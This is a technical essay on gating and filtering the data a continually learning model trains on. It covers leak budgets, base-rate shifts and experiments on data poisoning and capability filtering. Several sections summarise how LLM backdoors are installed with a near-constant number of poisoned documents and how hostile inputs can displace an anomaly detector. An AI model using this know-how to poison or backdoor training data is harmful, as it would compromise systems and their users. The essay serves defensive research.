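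When out-of-domain inputs look more like in-domain ones, there may be no sensible threshold. If their mean score is 3 instead of 0, equal costs and a base rate of 1% put the threshold so low that the gate accepts all but about two of the 100,000 out-of-domain inputs. A cost ratio of 1,000 puts it so high that the gate accepts only about 250 of them but rejects 97% of in-domain inputs. In this situation, the operator would do better to look for another score.

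The rule also needs p_out, which developers rarely have. *SCOD* (2024), on selective classification with out-of-distribution data, proves that without assumptions about the distributions, no method can reliably use in-domain examples alone to learn a near-optimal rule for accepting and rejecting inputs. It proposes adding an unlabelled sample that mixes in-domain and out-of-domain inputs. Such a sample takes less work to collect than a labelled one, but for a gate, developers must collect it from the stream before the gate filters it.

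### Three ways to state a limit

Costs are hard to put into numbers, so an operator may prefer to set a limit directly. Franc and colleagues replace costs with a minimum a and either a maximum β or a minimum precision. For a learner that trains over a long deployment, a limit on the total number of leaks is a further option. The highest β that each permits is

- for a fixed error rate, the chosen β itself;
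- for a contamination share of at most q, β ≤ q(1 − π)a / ((1 − q)π);
- for an expected total of at most K leaks, β ≤ K / (Nπ).

Setting c ≤ q in Bayes' rule and solving for β gives the formula for the share. Solving Nπβ ≤ K for β gives the formula for the total. The table compares them for a fixed β of 0.1%, a share of 0.1% and a total of 100 leaks, with a = 95%.

| π | N | β under the fixed rate | β under the share limit | β under the total limit |
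|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 million | 0.1% | 95% | 1% |
| 1% | 10 million | 0.1% | 9.4% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 million | 0.1% | 9.4% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10 million | 0.1% | 0.86% | 0.01% |

In the running example, a fixed rate of 0.1% and a limit of 100 total leaks are the same requirement. Limiting leaks to a 0.1% share of accepted inputs is far looser, since it allows about 9,400 leaks. If the stream becomes ten times as long, the fixed rate and the share limit both allow ten times as many leaks, while the limit on the total requires β to fall to a tenth of its old value. If the base rate rises tenfold instead, the limit on the total again requires a tenth of the old β. The share limit requires slightly less than a tenth, because the number of accepted in-domain inputs also falls.

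A gate can also meet some share limits by accepting inputs at random. This is possible in the first row of the table because the permitted β of 95% equals a. The same is true whenever q equals the base rate. For example, if a stream is already 99% pure, an operator can promise 99% pure data without any filtering.

Rejecting every input would satisfy any of these limits, so Franc and colleagues always add a minimum value for a. The two requirements may be incompatible. With the normal scores above, for example, no threshold gives both a β of 0.1% and an a of 95%. The operator then has to find a better score, accept less in-domain data or loosen the limit.

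Franc and colleagues point out that the best gate under a fixed limit β does not depend on π, so the operator can choose it before knowing π. Uncertainty about π then affects the number of leaks rather than the choice of threshold.

### When the base rate moves

The calculations so far treat π as constant, but it can change during a deployment even if the gate stays exactly the same. If input i is out-of-domain with probability π_i and β stays fixed, the expected number of leaks is

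β(π_1 + π_2 + … + π_N).

Only the average base rate matters for the total, but a short rise can increase that average substantially. Suppose the base rate is 1% for 95% of the run and 10% for the remaining 5%. The 9.5 million ordinary inputs include 95,000 out-of-domain ones, and the other 500,000 include 50,000. Expected leaks rise from 100 to 145 for the strict gate and from 60,000 to 87,000 for the benchmark-like gate. During the rise, the strict gate lets in 50 leaks instead of 5, and the contamination share of the accepted data is about 11 times its usual level. A learner that updates several times a day would take in those 50 leaks within a few updates.

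A threshold chosen for the old base rate is also wrong during the rise. With the normal scores and a cost ratio of 1,000, the best λ rises from 2.58 to 3.18 when π goes from 1% to 10%. Over the 500,000 inputs, the old threshold would allow about 250 leaks. The new one would allow about 37, but would wrongly reject about 58,000 more inputs. At this cost ratio, the change is well worth making if the operator knows that the base rate has moved.

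User behaviour gives reason to expect such changes. A coding assistant might become popular with lawyers because it drafts contracts well, or a news event might lead many users to ask it the same unrelated question. There could also be a feedback loop. If leaks about contracts made the assistant better at contracts, more people would use it for them, which would raise π and produce more leaks. Poor answers outside the domain could instead drive those users away and lower π.

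Growth can lower the base rate too. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more log records without a matching increase in intrusions, so intrusions would make up a shrinking share of the data. At a gate, such dilution lowers the contamination share but not the number of leaks. If in-domain traffic doubles and out-of-domain traffic stays the same, c falls by about half and the number of leaks doesn't change.

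The accepted data alone will not show a change in π. Every accepted input has a score above λ, and the gate cannot distinguish a leak with a score of 4 from an in-domain input with the same score. Huang and colleagues describe the same obstacle in datasets built by a detector, where the detector would not have accepted the false items if the builders could pick them out.

Counting rejected inputs helps a little in detecting a rise in π. The gate accepts a share πβ + (1 − π)a of the stream. With the strict gate, this share falls from 94.1% to 85.5% when π goes from 1% to 10%, and an operator who logs rejections would notice. But the share would fall by the same amount if π stayed at 1% and a dropped to 86.4%, for instance because a new camera made in-domain pictures look unfamiliar, and the number of leaks would then be unchanged. The signal is also weaker with the benchmark-like gate, a fall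 from 94.65% to 91.5%, because it accepts most of the extra out-of-domain inputs.

A single acceptance rate can't determine π, β and a. Huang and colleagues could separate them because they had an official calendar that identified the real events independently of the detector. The operator of a domain gate has no such calendar, so somebody has to label a sample of the stream, including inputs the gate rejected.

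## When the total of leaks matters and when their share does

A longer stream brings more leaks without changing the contamination share c. Whether the extra leaks do more harm depends on how the learner stores what it learns. For a simple learner that keeps a running average of the inputs it accepts, harm depends on the share of leaks, because every clean input pulls the average back towards the domain. The number of leaks matters instead if the learner keeps a list of facts, because a clean input about something else removes nothing from the list. A neural network can respond in both ways.

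### A running average with forgetting

Suppose each accepted input x changes the average from m to

m′ = (1 − η)m + ηx,

where η is the weight of the newest input. Every new input shrinks the weight of all earlier ones by a factor of 1 − η, so the learner's memory covers roughly the last 1/η inputs.

Let in-domain inputs have mean μ and leaks have mean μ + Δ, so that Δ is the distance between leaked and clean data. The mean accepted input is then μ + cΔ. If d is the expected displacement of the average from μ, subtracting μ from both sides of the update and taking expectations gives

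d′ = (1 − η)d + ηcΔ.

The displacement stops changing when d′ = d, which gives

d = cΔ.

If the displacement starts at zero, it is cΔ[1 − (1 − η)^t] after t accepted inputs, so it rises towards cΔ and never exceeds it. This limit does not depend on η or on the length of the deployment. With the strict gate, the average settles about 0.001% of the way from the clean data to the leaked data, and with the benchmark-like gate, 0.63% of the way.

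The forgetting rate does affect how the displacement varies over time. With η = 0.001, the memory covers about 1,000 inputs, but the strict gate lets in only one leak per 94,000 accepted inputs. Each leak moves the average by 0.001Δ, and this shift almost disappears after 10,000 clean inputs. The 0.001% is therefore an average over short disturbances and the long undisturbed periods between them.

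A burst of leaks is much worse. If the gate accepts 1,000 near-copies in a row, the average moves 63% of the way to the leaked data, even though those copies make up only 0.01% of everything the learner accepts in the whole run. A limit on the share has to hold over a stretch about as long as the learner's memory, because a low share over the whole run doesn't rule out a period in which the learner is badly wrong.

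### How far hostile inputs can move a centre

So far Δ has been fixed, but an attacker can choose new inputs as the learner moves. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out the worst case for a simple detector used in computer security. The detector stores the centre of the data it has accepted, and it accepts a new input if the input lies within a fixed radius of that centre. Each accepted input moves the centre, so the detector is both the learner and the gate. They assume that the detector starts from clean data and that the attacker knows its exact state. They measure the centre's displacement D in the attacker's chosen direction, in units of the acceptance radius.

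Their bounds start from the fact that an accepted input lies at most one radius from the current centre. If the learner gives that input weight w, the input can move the centre by at most w radii.

Suppose first that the learner remembers everything, starting with n clean inputs, and then receives only hostile ones. The k-th hostile input has a weight of 1/(n + k), so after i of them

D ≤ 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

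Each additional input moves the centre less than the one before. Moving the centre takes at least 1.7n hostile inputs for one radius, 19n for three radii and 147n for five.

A learner like this also adapts more and more slowly to real changes in its domain, which defeats the purpose of continual learning. If it instead keeps a fixed window of n inputs, every new input has a weight of 1/n, and the bound becomes

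D ≤ i/n.

Moving the average three radii now takes only 3n hostile inputs. This is exact if the learner makes room by removing one input's worth of the current average, and holds in expectation if it removes a stored input at random. Removing the stored input closest to the new one doesn't help much. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations with n = 100, the displacement still grew linearly, and it grew faster when the inputs had more dimensions.

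Both bounds depend on the count because no clean data arrives to pull the centre back. For the fixed window, Kloft and Laskov also consider a mixed stream, in which each training input is hostile with probability ν and otherwise clean. The clean inputs are centred on the starting point. A hostile input pushes the centre forward by at most 1/n, and a clean one pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change at each step is therefore at most

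[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n.

This is zero at D = ν/(1 − ν), and the expected displacement never exceeds that value, however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.053 radii if 5% of the training data is hostile, 0.25 radii at 20%, and one radius at 50%.

The limit is slightly higher than the 0.05 that the running-average formula gives for a 5% share of leaks at a fixed distance of one radius, because hostile inputs can stay one radius ahead of the moving centre. Their distance from the clean data is therefore D + 1. Substituting this into d = cΔ gives D = ν(D + 1), so D = ν/(1 − ν).

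Kloft and Laskov checked the formula by simulation, with ν = 5%, a window of 100,000 and clean points spread evenly over a two-dimensional disc. The displacement, averaged over ten runs, closely followed the predicted curve over 500,000 steps. The curve reaches 0.052 radii by the end. About 25,000 hostile inputs had arrived by then, and without clean data between them they could have moved the centre by 0.25 radii.

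That calculation assumes that the learner always accepts clean inputs. In practice, some of them fall outside the radius as the centre moves, and they then stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap α on the share of clean inputs that the learner may reject. If it exceeds the cap, the system restores a safe earlier state. The bound on the expected displacement becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

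The cap appears twice in the formula. Losing up to a share α of the clean inputs weakens the pull back, which gives the 1 − α in the denominator. The lost inputs also come mainly from the side the centre is moving away from, so the remaining ones can lean towards the attacker's side by up to α, which adds the extra term in the numerator. The proof requires the clean data to be symmetric along the direction of attack.

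With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, the bound is 0.058 radii, only slightly above 0.053. With α = 5%, the false-rejection rate at the usual threshold, the bound is 0.108, about twice as large. At this α, the bound is too loose to be useful when hostile inputs are rare, because it would be 0.053 even with no hostile inputs.

Kloft and Laskov also tested the theory on recorded web traffic. They calculated that one type of attack would succeed only if hostile inputs made up at least 15.2% of the training data. In simulations, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

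These bounds don't carry over directly to a neural network, which has many parameters and doesn't simply average its inputs. They are also pessimistic about accidental leaks, which are unlikely to push the learner in the same direction unless they come from one blind spot in the gate. But the bounds may be too optimistic in treating ν as constant, because the acceptance region moves with the centre, so a displaced learner may accept more out-of-domain inputs and raise ν. This feedback can occur when the gate scores inputs with the learner's own network, but a frozen gate separate from the learner avoids it. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) derives robustness guarantees for online learners on the same kind of mixed stream, against attackers who adapt as training proceeds.

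### When a network dilutes leaks and when it doesn't

Some networks should respond to small amounts of contamination much as an average does. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves this for a model with a smooth loss and a well-defined optimum on clean data. The model's parameters shift in proportion to the contaminated share. Its loss on clean data rises with the square of that share, because the model starts at the minimum of that loss, where a small change in the parameters barely affects it.

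The model's loss on the leaked material isn't at its minimum, so it falls in direct proportion to c. For example, if a model has one parameter θ, a loss of θ²/2 on the domain and a loss of (θ − 1)²/2 on the leaked material, training on the mixture settles at θ = c. With the benchmark-like gate, the domain loss rises by 0.00002, while the loss on the leaked material falls by 0.0063, about 300 times as much. A regression test on the domain could easily miss this change.

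Halder and colleagues found that the language models they trained didn't follow this square law. They suggest that rare, informative examples may explain why, and study these in a simpler model where each training example affects only one of many features. If each feature has many clean examples, they dilute the effect of a bad one. If each has only a few, most features receive no bad examples, but a single bad example can dominate the feature it affects.

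The strict gate accepts 100 leaks and 9.4 million clean inputs. If the learner had 1,000 features of this kind, each would receive about 9,400 clean examples, enough to outweigh a single leak. With 10 million features, each would receive about one clean example, and the leaks could spoil up to 100 features. The number of spoiled features would then grow with the number of leaks, and more clean data about other features would not repair them.

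The model is highly simplified, and Halder and colleagues say its connection to real language models still depends on unproven assumptions. But leaks through a domain gate may often resemble the case with few clean examples, since an out-of-domain input can concern a topic absent from the in-domain data. For instance, more Python code does not help a coding assistant correct a leaked passage of contract law.

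### Facts that accumulate

Research on how language models learn facts often uses counts. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats recall of a fact as a function of how many times the fact appeared in training, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that a model's knowledge correlates with how often the material appeared in its training data.

Suppose, for illustration, that a learner picks up a topic once it has trained on five leaked examples of it. With the strict gate and 100 equally common outside topics, a run of 10 million inputs produces one leak per topic on average. A given topic has a 0.4% chance of reaching five leaks, and there is a 31% chance that at least one of the 100 does. After 100 million inputs, the average is ten leaks per topic and about 97 of the 100 topics have reached five, though the contamination share is still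 0.001%.

If all the leaks concerned one topic, the learner would reach five leaks after about 500,000 inputs on average. The number of leaks per topic is therefore what matters, and a blind spot in the gate can make it reach five quickly.

Clean data can still affect such learning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect, although too much clean data weakens it again when there are few poisoned examples. Capping the total number of leaks is therefore a cautious way to limit such learning, but the total doesn't determine exactly what the model will learn.

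The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs s clean examples to get a prediction right, a training set of T examples can tolerate at most about T/s poisoned ones. Above that limit, a random sample of s examples would be expected to contain at least one poisoned example. For a training set of 9.4 million accepted inputs, the limit is roughly 9,400 leaks if s is 1,000, but only 94 if s is 100,000. The limit grows in proportion to the training set, so it amounts to a share of about 1/s.

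The conjecture concerns attacks on particular predictions, and *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) warns that extending it to a whole distribution may overstate the harm. The conjecture also covers only damage to a task for which the learner has clean data. Efficient learning helps protect such a task, because a small s raises the tolerable number of leaks, but it is a disadvantage for confinement, because an efficient learner may need fewer leaks to pick up an outside skill.

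### What forgetting does to the count

Forgetting can stop the total from growing indefinitely. Suppose each leaked example adds one unit to a stored association, and each accepted input reduces the total by a fraction δ. The total then settles at c/δ, where c is the contamination share and 1/δ is the length of the memory. With a memory of one million accepted inputs, the total under the strict gate would settle at the equivalent of about 11 leaks, however long the learner ran. Without forgetting, it would reach 100 after 10 million inputs and keep rising. Replaying stored examples counteracts forgetting.

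Real networks don't forget at one fixed rate. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 20 invented facts, one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when they had taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact.

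A second experiment showed that how well the model remembered a fact depended mostly on the later training. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, varying the method for each stage separately. Accuracy on the first fact was 44 to 48% if the later facts came with varied examples and 8 to 9% if they came as repeated statements, whichever method they had used for the first fact. How long a leak lasts may therefore depend heavily on the clean data that follows it. However, training on repeated statements also changed the model's weights more, which confounds the comparison.

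A model may still retain a fact when it can't answer questions about it. In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about an earlier fact, yet its probability for a sentence stating that fact remained well above the original level. The median case kept 69% of the initial gain in log-probability. In most of its answers, the model gave the newest fact instead. O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that anyone could recover the old facts, and 20 facts are very few compared with the number a long deployment could involve. Still, an operator shouldn't subtract old leaks from a count just because the model no longer reveals what it learned from them.

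### Which budget to set

A limit on the share of leaks suits a learner whose outputs depend on averages that plenty of clean data keeps correcting, such as a detector that tracks the centre of normal web traffic. The operator should measure the share over the span of the learner's memory and set a lower limit if leaks can lie far from the clean data.

A limit on the total number of leaks suits a learner that can retain individual facts or associations, especially if the gate is meant to keep the learner ignorant of a subject. For example, a language model that must not learn dangerous biology needs a limit on the number of leaks about that subject, and extra training on harmless text is no reason to raise the limit. An operator could count only recent leaks on the grounds that the model forgets, but only with evidence that the older ones no longer affect it.

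A large neural network may need limits on both the share of leaks and their total. In the running example, a 0.1% share limit allows roughly 9,400 leaks, which could be harmless to an average but far too many for a single dangerous topic. A limit on the total is also harder to keep over time, because a steady leak rate eventually exceeds it.

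## Experiments on how much leaked data changes a model

The case for limiting either the count or the share of leaks is based on simplified learners, and only training runs can show how a real network responds. Researchers have trained language models on data containing a known amount of unwanted text, and have let image classifiers update themselves on streams that mix known and unknown classes. Nobody designed these experiments to test a domain gate, so applying the results to one takes some interpretation.

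### The same count at very different shares

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through its training data. The documents were meant to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish after the trigger.

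The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

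Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest model sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text, and the backdoor took hold to a similar degree. Dilution therefore made little difference over a fourfold range of clean data, even when model size stayed the same. Holding size fixed matters because larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden an effect of dilution.

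In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, on data with between 0.1% and 5% poisoned samples. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples used in training, but more were needed in total when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, scattered leaks would train in this kind of behavior more efficiently than a burst, whereas a burst does the most damage to a running average. The strict gate's leaks are about as scattered as possible, since an update rarely contains more than one.

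Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed varied with how the poisoned examples were mixed into the data, but Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and drew no rule. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, the effect again depended on the number of poisoned examples. That experiment is closer to the case of a model that keeps learning after release.

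These results show that the number of poisoned documents can matter, but they don't show that 250 accidental leaks would teach a model a domain. The poisoned documents all repeated one lesson designed to be easy to learn, and the clean text contained no examples of the trigger that could have contradicted it. Accidental leaks would usually be about many different things. The closest accidental equivalent is a flaw that makes a gate accept hundreds of near-copies of one input.

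The results are a more direct problem for limits on the share of leaked data. About 1 in 94,000 of the inputs that the strict gate accepts is a leak. At that share, a training set of 260 billion tokens could contain about 2.8 million tokens of poison, or about 1,600 documents of the length used in these experiments. That is more than six times the number that was enough to poison the model.

### What a filter's misses teach

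Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, studied leaks of ordinary text. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple short stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the domain to keep out. They left a chosen percentage of the Spanish stories unlabeled, and a filter removed only the labeled ones. The unlabeled percentage is the filter's β. They measured the model's loss on Spanish, which is higher when the model predicts Spanish text less well.

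The loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few stories. With a β of 1%, the model already predicted Spanish better than one trained with a perfect filter. But a β of 1% still let through a lot of Spanish, about 7 million tokens, since a β of 20% corresponded to 144 million. Spanish made up more than half of all the text, so the experiment's base rate was far higher than the 1% in the running example.

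In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found a similar pattern when they tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models. Their classifier initially disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped a growing share of its decisions at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. The first small increases in error made the filter much less effective, and later increases made less difference. The flips also made the filter discard harmless text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of β.

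If gates behave the same way, the first leaks do the most harm. Lowering β from 60% to 50% would then prevent much less harm than lowering it from 10% to nearly zero, although both changes keep out the same number of inputs.

Rathi and Radford's main comparison reveals a kind of leak that β doesn't include. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages filtered in two ways. One method discards whole documents that a classifier labels medical. The other either replaces individual medical tokens with a placeholder or leaves them visible but doesn't train the model to predict them. They then calculated how many times less compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest models, the factor was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token replacement.

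Part of that difference probably comes from medical passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford give the earlier example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They didn't separately measure how much the medical passages contributed, and the two filters also used different classifiers and thresholds.

The same thing can happen at a gate that accepts or rejects whole inputs. Suppose a programmer pastes two pages of a contract into a long coding session. The gate correctly accepts the session because it is in-domain as a whole, but the learner also trains on the contract. An operator who measures β on whole inputs will underestimate how much out-of-domain text reaches the learner.

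A poor classifier can still make a good filter if its threshold is strict enough. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that discarded up to half of all tokens. The strictest ones removed nearly all the medical text, and the larger models could still learn most other subjects from what was left, though they did somewhat worse on everything. As usual, lowering β meant accepting less in-domain data, which does less harm to a learner that needs fewer examples.

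### Setting parameters aside for the misses

Shilov and colleagues' own proposal is to accept that a filter will miss some text and to control where in the network the model stores what it learns from it. They call the method selective gradient masking. In the Spanish experiment they set aside a small part of each layer, namely one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 hidden units. Training then treats three groups of text differently:

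- On text labelled as Spanish, the training program computes the gradient for the whole network but sets it to zero outside the reserved part. Only the reserved parameters change.
- On text labelled as English, it switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, which includes the missed Spanish, it trains the whole network as usual.

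At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero and so deletes what they had learned.

The method depends on what happens to the third group. A missed Spanish story can change any of the model's parameters, but most of the correction goes to the reserved ones, because they have already learned Spanish from the labelled stories and the network uses them to predict the missed story too. To check this, Shilov and colleagues switched off all masking in a trained model and measured how strongly each kind of text would change each part, relative to the size of its parameters. Spanish text would mainly have changed the reserved part, and English text the rest. The difference was less clear for the unreserved parameters, where Spanish text still produced sizeable gradients. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size.

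They express the result as a ratio they call leakage. They first trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and plotted how loss changed with the number of Spanish tokens. They then used this curve to find how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match a masked model's loss. A masked model whose training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Its leakage is 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.7%. Plain filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, so the model learned as much Spanish from masking with a β of 20% as it would have from plain filtering with a β of about 0.13%.

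Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, even though the reserved part stayed the same size and so became a smaller fraction of the network. In the largest model, leakage was between 0.5% and 2% for any β up to 40%. If the same ratio applied to the running example, 100 leaks would teach the learner as much as one or two. The ratio can't safely be applied to the 60,000 leaks, because a β of 60% is outside the tested range.

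In a second experiment, on Wikipedia, the method needed about 5 to 6% more computing than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. It also requires the learner to train on labelled text from the forbidden domain. A gated system could use some of its rejected inputs for this, but before the deletion step, the model would contain the knowledge that the gate was supposed to keep out. A model with 64 million parameters is also tiny by current standards, so the downward trend would have to continue to much larger sizes to apply to a commercial model.

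### How much text brings the knowledge back

Another way to measure how well filtering removed a subject is to train the filtered model on that subject and count the tokens it needs to match an unfiltered model. Researchers use this test to simulate tampering by someone who has a copy of the weights. Published counts range from about 100,000 tokens to more than 300 million.

The lowest come from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). Like Rathi and Radford, they removed medical text from educational web pages and trained models on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical research papers, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They also tested their own method, which adds active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in the reverse direction on the removed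 medical text, which makes it worse at predicting that text. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

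With document filtering, the number falls only slightly as model size increases, although the largest model had trained on about nine times as much other text as the smallest. Training longer on clean text therefore gave no extra protection. Suppression increased protection by a factor of 20 in the largest model, with little effect on its general loss.

Shilov and colleagues report much larger numbers. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to filter out biology. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million biology tokens to catch up. A model whose training data also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment needed 92 million, as did the model with gradient masking.

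O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. They fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to biological threats, and report that the models resisted this attack throughout.

These numbers differ so much partly because the tests use different definitions of catching up. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned medicine from web pages but was tested on research papers. Fine-tuning on PubMed teaches a model the vocabulary and layout of such papers as well as their content, so a fine-tuned model can match the unfiltered model's loss while having learned less medicine. The largest unfiltered model was trained on about 4 billion tokens of the kind the filter removed, and 0.1 million tokens are unlikely to have replaced all of that.

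In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on about 137 million tokens of articles like the test articles, so style gave the fine-tuned models no such advantage. The fine-tuned models needed roughly two-thirds of the original amount. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions about specific facts, which is probably harder to learn than predicting typical biology prose.

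The fine-tuning procedures also differed. For each model, Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that reached the goal with the fewest tokens. A single fine-tuning step in the Wikipedia experiment used 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice the total that Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models needed, so the Wikipedia experiment could not have produced a result as low as theirs. Nobody has run all these tests on the same model, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

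For a gate, the higher figures are better evidence about lost knowledge, and the lowest is better treated as a warning about how quickly a model can adapt to a new kind of text. Even the lowest figure assumes an attacker who feeds the model concentrated data under ideal conditions, whereas leaks arrive a few at a time among clean inputs, and the model trains on them at a learning rate the operator chose for other purposes.

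O'Brien and colleagues' filter had a β of about 2% on scientific papers, yet the filtered models still scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Some leaks are evidently tolerable in a training run of that size, though nobody knows how many there were. Further fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text also left the models' knowledge of the forbidden subject unchanged. This is reassuring for a gated learner because it suggests that clean updates don't bring back what filtering kept out. However, the models could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt, so neither a filter nor a gate on training controls what a model does with text from a user.

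### Models that update on a live stream

The language models in these experiments trained on fixed datasets. The experiments most similar to a gated learner in deployment are on test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier adjusts itself to the unlabelled images it is classifying. A common method, Tent, changes a few parameters to make the classifier more confident in its current predictions. This helps when the images are blurred or noisy but show familiar classes, but when they show unfamiliar ones, it makes the classifier more confident in a wrong answer.

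In *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) were the first to test this over a long run with unfamiliar classes in the stream. Their classifier was trained to recognize the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Half of each batch was corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, and the other half was equally corrupted photographs of house numbers. They cycled through 15 types of corruption 50 times without resetting the model. The table shows the error rate on the familiar classes, which was 18.27% for a classifier that didn't adapt.

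| Stream and method | After 1 round | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes only, Tent | 12.56% | 45.84% |
| Half house numbers, Tent | 27.80% | 85.22% |
| Half house numbers, Tent with a filter | 14.94% | 15.77% |

Guessing would give an error of 90%, so the unfiltered model ended up almost useless. Tent also got much worse without any house numbers, because it kept learning from its own mistakes. Out-of-domain inputs therefore account for only part of the damage. The filter lets the model train on a picture only if the adapted model is at least as confident in the original model's answer as the original model was. Filtering almost stopped Tent's decline in this experiment, but with another adaptation method, SWR, the filtered error still rose from 27.52% to 72.58%.

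This is one of the few experiments as long as the running example. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so 50 rounds of 15 corruptions come to 7.5 million familiar inputs and as many unfamiliar ones, though the same pictures are reused throughout.

The filter worked less well than the low error suggests. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) measured how often several methods let unfamiliar images into their updates, again with house numbers as the unfamiliar half. Lee and colleagues' filter accepted 47% of them. The best method, UniEnt, accepted 23%. The worst, SAR, accepted 91%, although Li and Shelhamer ran it on a type of network that SAR's designers advise against. At these rates, the 100,000 out-of-domain inputs in the running example would produce 47,000, 23,000 and 91,000 leaks.

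A learner can therefore take in many leaks while its accuracy on the domain stays almost the same. An operator who watches only that accuracy won't notice the leaks, and may make the gate worse by tuning it for accuracy. When Li and Shelhamer chose the confidence threshold that gave the highest accuracy on familiar classes, the classifiers rejected almost no unfamiliar images.

Li and Shelhamer then varied the share of unfamiliar images in each batch. For this they used ImageNet pictures with heavy corruption, mixed with pictures of related objects outside ImageNet's classes. These are the accuracies on familiar classes, compared with 18.2% for the same network without adaptation:

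| Method | 25% unfamiliar | 50% unfamiliar | 75% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, no filter | 7.2% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| SAR | 29.6% | 26.3% | 18.4% |
| UniEnt | 36.7% | 35.5% | 32.4% |
| Lee and colleagues' filter | 40.1% | 38.3% | 35.0% |

In this table, accuracy always fell as the share of unfamiliar images rose, but the two best methods lost only about four or five percentage points when that share tripled. Unfamiliar images were again not the main cause of Tent's failure, since it reached only 9.64% accuracy when all the images were familiar.

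Much of the sensitivity to the mixture came from the network's design. The network in the table uses batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals by their average and spread over the current batch, so unfamiliar images affect how the network processes the familiar ones beside them. With SAR, a vision transformer, which normalises each image separately, had an accuracy of 54 to 56% at all three shares. Long bursts of unfamiliar images also had a fairly small effect. With Lee and colleagues' filter, accuracy fell from 37.8% to 35.1% when one, two or three whole batches of unfamiliar images came between the familiar ones.

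A burst may still weaken the gate. During one run of unfamiliar batches, the classifier grew more confident in its wrong answers, and a gate that scores inputs by confidence would then accept more inputs like them. This evidence is weak because the loss changed by an average of only 0.018 per step, with a standard deviation almost ten times as large.

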